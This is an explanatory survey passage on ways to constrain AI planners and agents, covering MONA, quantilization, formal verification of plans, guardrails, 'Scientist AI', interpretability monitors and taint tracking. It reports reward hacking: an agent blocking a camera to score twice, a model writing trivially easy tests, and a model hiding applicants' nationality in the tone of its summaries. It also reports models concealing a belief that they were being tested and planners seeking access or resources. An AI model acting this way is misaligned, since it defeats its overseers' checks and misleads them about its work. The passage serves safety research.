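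### When users ask for the wrong thing

Being able to set an agent's goal doesn't help people who choose the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, trace many of these mistakes to users who misunderstand what the agent can do. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea and imagines it climbing a ladder to get the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, and the quickest way for it to make tea is with poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard.

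They define a goal as misaligned if the robot has a plan that achieves what the user asked for but not everything the user wants. Whether a request is safe therefore depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as the wording. If the kitchen contained only good tea leaves, "make some tea" might be an adequate goal.

Users leave out things they can't imagine happening any other way, such as tea containing water, so asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't solve the problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot instead starts from a plan the user suggests and works out what it would achieve if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. The result includes everything the user wants, along with side effects such as having used the ladder. If the robot can achieve all of it another way, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those it expects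 to be most informative.

To judge which facts the user cares about, the robot considers which of them would explain the effort in the suggested plan. It gives each fact a weight of

exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that includes the fact|),

where both costs assume that the user's beliefs are true. Suppose the user's plan has five actions: fetch the ladder, put it in place, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. Making tea with the poor leaves takes only two. With β = 1, "the tea is made with good leaves" gets a weight of e⁰ = 1, because there is no cheaper way to get them. "The tea contains water" gets e⁻³, or 0.05, because the two-action plan would also achieve it. "The robot used the ladder" gets a weight of 1 as well, so the robot has to ask about it. Once the user says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can look for another way to get the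 good leaves.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, after removing one fact from each goal and introducing errors into the simulated user's beliefs. In 13 of them, the robot found a plan certain to satisfy the user without asking any questions. It did less well on problems about stacking blocks, and in one of these it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible seven questions.

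The method's main weakness is that it assumes the robot already has an accurate description of the user's inaccurate beliefs. The robot also needs an explicit model of its own actions and a planner that accepts new goals. An agent built like STRIPS has both, but a trained network may have neither.

### Rewarding one step at a time

If nobody can specify the goal exactly, developers can limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan for it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines steps that would not earn a high reward separately to get one in a way its designers wouldn't want.

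Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if the reward for that action plus all expected later rewards is high. MONA counts only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

In one test, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. If the intended solution takes five steps, it earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 even if it takes twenty steps, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 immediately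 for a push towards the camera, and the reward for the second box isn't credited to that push. The overseer's approval is based on the intended solution, so it adds no incentive to block the camera.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. This model got higher rewards than one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

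In a third test, the model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without knowing the applicant's nationality.

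The source of the approval is crucial. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action looks sensible to the overseer in advance, not how well it turned out. If the overseer let every episode finish and used the final reward as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

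For the same reason, MONA can stop an agent from taking good actions that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could still usually detect and correct.

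MONA changes only what training rewards, so developers don't need to find a planner to use it, but it also doesn't remove a planner that is already there. A model that picked up long-term aims elsewhere, such as from its pretraining text, could still pursue them over many steps. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers have to make each step small enough to judge, which may be difficult if the agent can do a lot of damage in one step.

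Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a learned model to provide the approval in the camera test. In the original data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned much. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to discover how to score with two.

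### Choosing at random among good plans

Another way to limit a planner is to stop it from always taking the plan with the highest score. When a score leaves something out, the highest-scoring plans often exploit the omission. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which an agent starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, and chooses at random from the top-scoring few per cent.

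Suppose the delivery robot has 1,000 plans based on what human couriers have done, with delivery times spread evenly from 2 to 12 minutes. The fastest plan involves speeding through a crowded canteen. The score doesn't penalize this because it counts only minutes.

| Robot chooses from | Average time | Chance of speeding through the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 7 minutes | 0.1% |
| The best 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1% |
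| The best 10 | 2.05 minutes | 10% |
| Only the best one | 2 minutes | 100% |

Choosing from the best 100 makes the robot almost as fast as possible and reduces the risk from 100% to 1%. In general, an agent that chooses from the best fraction q of its plans is at most 1/q times as likely to cause a given harm as one that chooses from all of them. This limit holds for any harm, so nobody has to anticipate it. With q = 0.1, the risk is at most ten times the risk of imitating a courier.

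The guarantee depends on how safe the original plans are. If the ten fastest of the 1,000 plans all went through the canteen, a robot choosing from the best ten would go through it every time. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. A robot that chooses afresh for each trip, with a 1% risk each time, has a 63% chance of speeding through the canteen at least once in 100 trips. Quantilization therefore suits occasional choices better than frequent ones. It also requires access to the step where the agent chooses between plans, which is easy with a built-in planner. For a language model, developers can sample many answers, score them and pick one of the better ones at random. This limits the selection between answers, but not any planning the model did while writing each one.

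### Checking plans before the agent acts

An overseer can also let the agent plan freely and reject plans that break a rule. The strongest version is a mathematical proof that the agent will never choose to break the rule. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have produced such proofs for BDI agents, which choose ready-made plans according to explicit beliefs and goals. They use a model checker, a program that runs the agent through every combination of beliefs its sensors could produce and checks whether any leads it to break the rule. They have applied this to the decision-making parts of satellites and cars that drive in convoy.

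For the delivery robot, the rule might be "never enter the canteen if you believe there are people in it". With three yes-or-no sensors, the robot can get eight combinations of readings at each step, or 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences over five steps. The checker can save work by merging sequences that leave the robot in the same state. But twenty sensors give more than a million combinations at each step, so researchers usually have to simplify the agent's surroundings to finish the proof.

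The proof covers what the agent chooses given what it believes. If the canteen sensor is broken, the robot can drive into a crowd without violating the rule. Dennis and Fisher accept this limit deliberately, because nobody can prove much about the whole physical world and engineers can test sensors separately. Their approach also depends on being able to read the agent's beliefs and plans in its program. A trained network has no equivalent list of beliefs and plans to check.

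In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an architecture that combines learned parts with this kind of explicit structure. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best score. Part of the score comes from a module that designers fix in advance and training can't change. LeCun has since argued that designers could build in guardrails the same way, such as a rule against a robot waving its arms while holding a knife near people. The planner would have to satisfy these guardrails whenever it chose an action, whatever task a user had given it.

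The guardrails apply to predictions, so they can fail when the predictions are wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's planner scores each route by its minutes plus a penalty of 100 for a collision, and picks the lowest expected score. The way through the canteen takes two minutes and has a 5% chance of a collision, so its score should be 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. The long corridor scores 5. But if the world model wasn't trained on crowded canteens and predicts no risk of collision, the canteen route scores only 2, and the robot takes it even though the guardrail is working as designed.

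Planning makes such errors matter more because a planner looks for plans that score well. A dangerous shortcut that the model wrongly predicts is safe will score very well. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten harmful plans. If the planner considers one harmful plan, there is a 10% chance that it gets through. If it considers ten, and the check misses each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a hundred, it is over 99.99%. If the harmful plans are also the fastest, the planner will pick one of those that got through. A check that works well on plans from an ordinary source may therefore fail on plans from a powerful planner.

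In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed requiring a proof that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a world model, or at least a limit on the probability of harm. The world model would be separate from the system, and experts could inspect it for mistakes. The difficulty is writing a model that covers everything relevant. This may be feasible for a lift or a power station, but it is much harder for an agent that writes emails, because the effects of an email depend on how people react.

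Another possibility is to verify a capable agent's plans using its own world model, which Richens, Abel and colleagues, in *General agents need world models*, suggest recovering from its choices. This model would contain the agent's own mistakes, so it couldn't show that the robot is wrong about the canteen, but it could show that the robot expected a collision and went ahead anyway. A separate model is therefore better for catching accidents, and the agent's own model is better for catching harm the agent foresees.

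This check may also conflict with short planning horizons. Richens and colleagues showed that agents with one-step goals don't need a world model, so an agent that has learned to respond to immediate approval might be safer in some respects but have no world model for an overseer to recover.

### Predicting without acting

Some researchers would rather avoid building agents. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have a world model but no goals in the world, so it would not need to plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail for other systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability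 that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

The guardrail would still depend on a model, but Scientist AI is meant to account for its uncertainty by averaging over many theories. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to one on which the chance is 20%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the action, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the more probable theory. Averaging does not protect against a danger that none of the theories includes.

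*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's related argument that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services rather than agents that seek power. It adds that there may still be pressures to make these systems more agent-like.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that leaving out the agent doesn't remove the danger. The essay describes a language model with no goals, no memory between answers and no plans longer than a few seconds of thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs all the code.

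This program is a simple agent that uses the model to generate and carry out ways to reach its goal. The model wrote it because it had learned to give good answers, not because it wanted to become an agent. A program that keeps working on a problem is a good answer to a question about how to get a lot of something. In the story, the program could then improve itself, for instance by adding ways to coordinate its many copies. Banning the model from calling itself wouldn't help, since it could recommend calling another model instead. The essay concludes that the danger comes from how strongly a system optimises its answers, and that agents are just an effective way to put those answers into practice.

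One reader objected that the essay separates planning from acting too neatly. Agents have to think while they carry out a plan, because things go wrong and circumstances change, so a system that only plans in advance lacks much of what makes an agent effective. The essay's author replied that the program in the story does think as it acts, since it gets new steps from the model when it needs them. On this view, suggesting a good next step is still different from taking it. *Agents are dangerous* accepts that optimisation can be dangerous by itself but considers agents more dangerous, because an agent with a general search process can optimise anything its world model covers.

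Another reader pointed out that a highly optimised answer can be harmless, since even the most accurate possible measurement of a piece of wood is just a number. The essay's author agreed, and explained that such an answer is safe because it has so little room to be anything else. This suggests a defence of Scientist AI. If someone asks how likely an online shop is to deliver 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow, the answer is a number between 0 and 1. Training would make that number accurate, whereas the model in the story could choose any text that seemed useful, including a program.

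The reply works as long as people use the system only for such questions. But anyone can write a few lines of code that list a thousand possible actions, ask the system how likely each is to succeed, and choose the most likely. The predictor then becomes the prediction step of a planner. To prevent this, developers would have to control who can ask questions and what happens to the answers. Leaving out the planner still has an advantage over using a network that might contain a planner nobody has found, because an agent appears only if somebody builds one.

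### When no part is separable

Overseers of large language models usually have no goal, model or planner to work with. Researchers have found plans for rhymes in some models, but no general planner with a goal they could replace. Reading a model's reasoning would help, and this is getting easier in some ways and harder in others. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that should improve safety within about 18 months. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

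This is partly because models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

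*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. This method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. A tool like this can give an overseer good reasons to investigate, but it doesn't provide a goal input to set or a complete plan to check.

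Developers can still change the whole policy through training without knowing its parts. If the delivery robot keeps speeding through the canteen, they can penalise it until it stops. But they may not know what the robot has learned. It might now avoid the canteen, avoid crowds, or avoid being seen in the canteen, and all three would earn the same reward if someone was watching on every training trip.

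Changing the environment or the agent's permissions can work regardless of what the agent has learned. A locked canteen door keeps an agent out whether it acts on a plan, a habit or a fixed rule, provided it can't open the door. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that language models will always need restrictions like this. They compute with activations rather than words, so neither their written reasoning nor a verbal description of their activations can be completely trusted to reflect what they are doing.

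Mickens recommends taint tracking, in which the surrounding system labels all data that comes from the model and tracks where it goes. Designers decide in advance which parts of the system this data must never influence. Suppose a company uses a language model to update the address on its website. The designers could let the model's output change the text of web pages but not the payroll or access permissions. If the model writes a file, and another program reads the file and tries to use it to change the payroll, the system blocks the change. The system can do this without determining whether the model planned the change, made a mistake or copied something from a web page.

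Such limits don't cover everything. A useful agent has to be able to influence something, and an email it is allowed to send can persuade a person to do what the agent can't. Designers also tend to approve permissions one at a time, while a planner can combine them. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five. People can't examine them all, and some may do harm that no single action would. A planner can find such a sequence even if nobody has tried it, and it may well search for sequences that gain access or resources, since these help with almost any goal.
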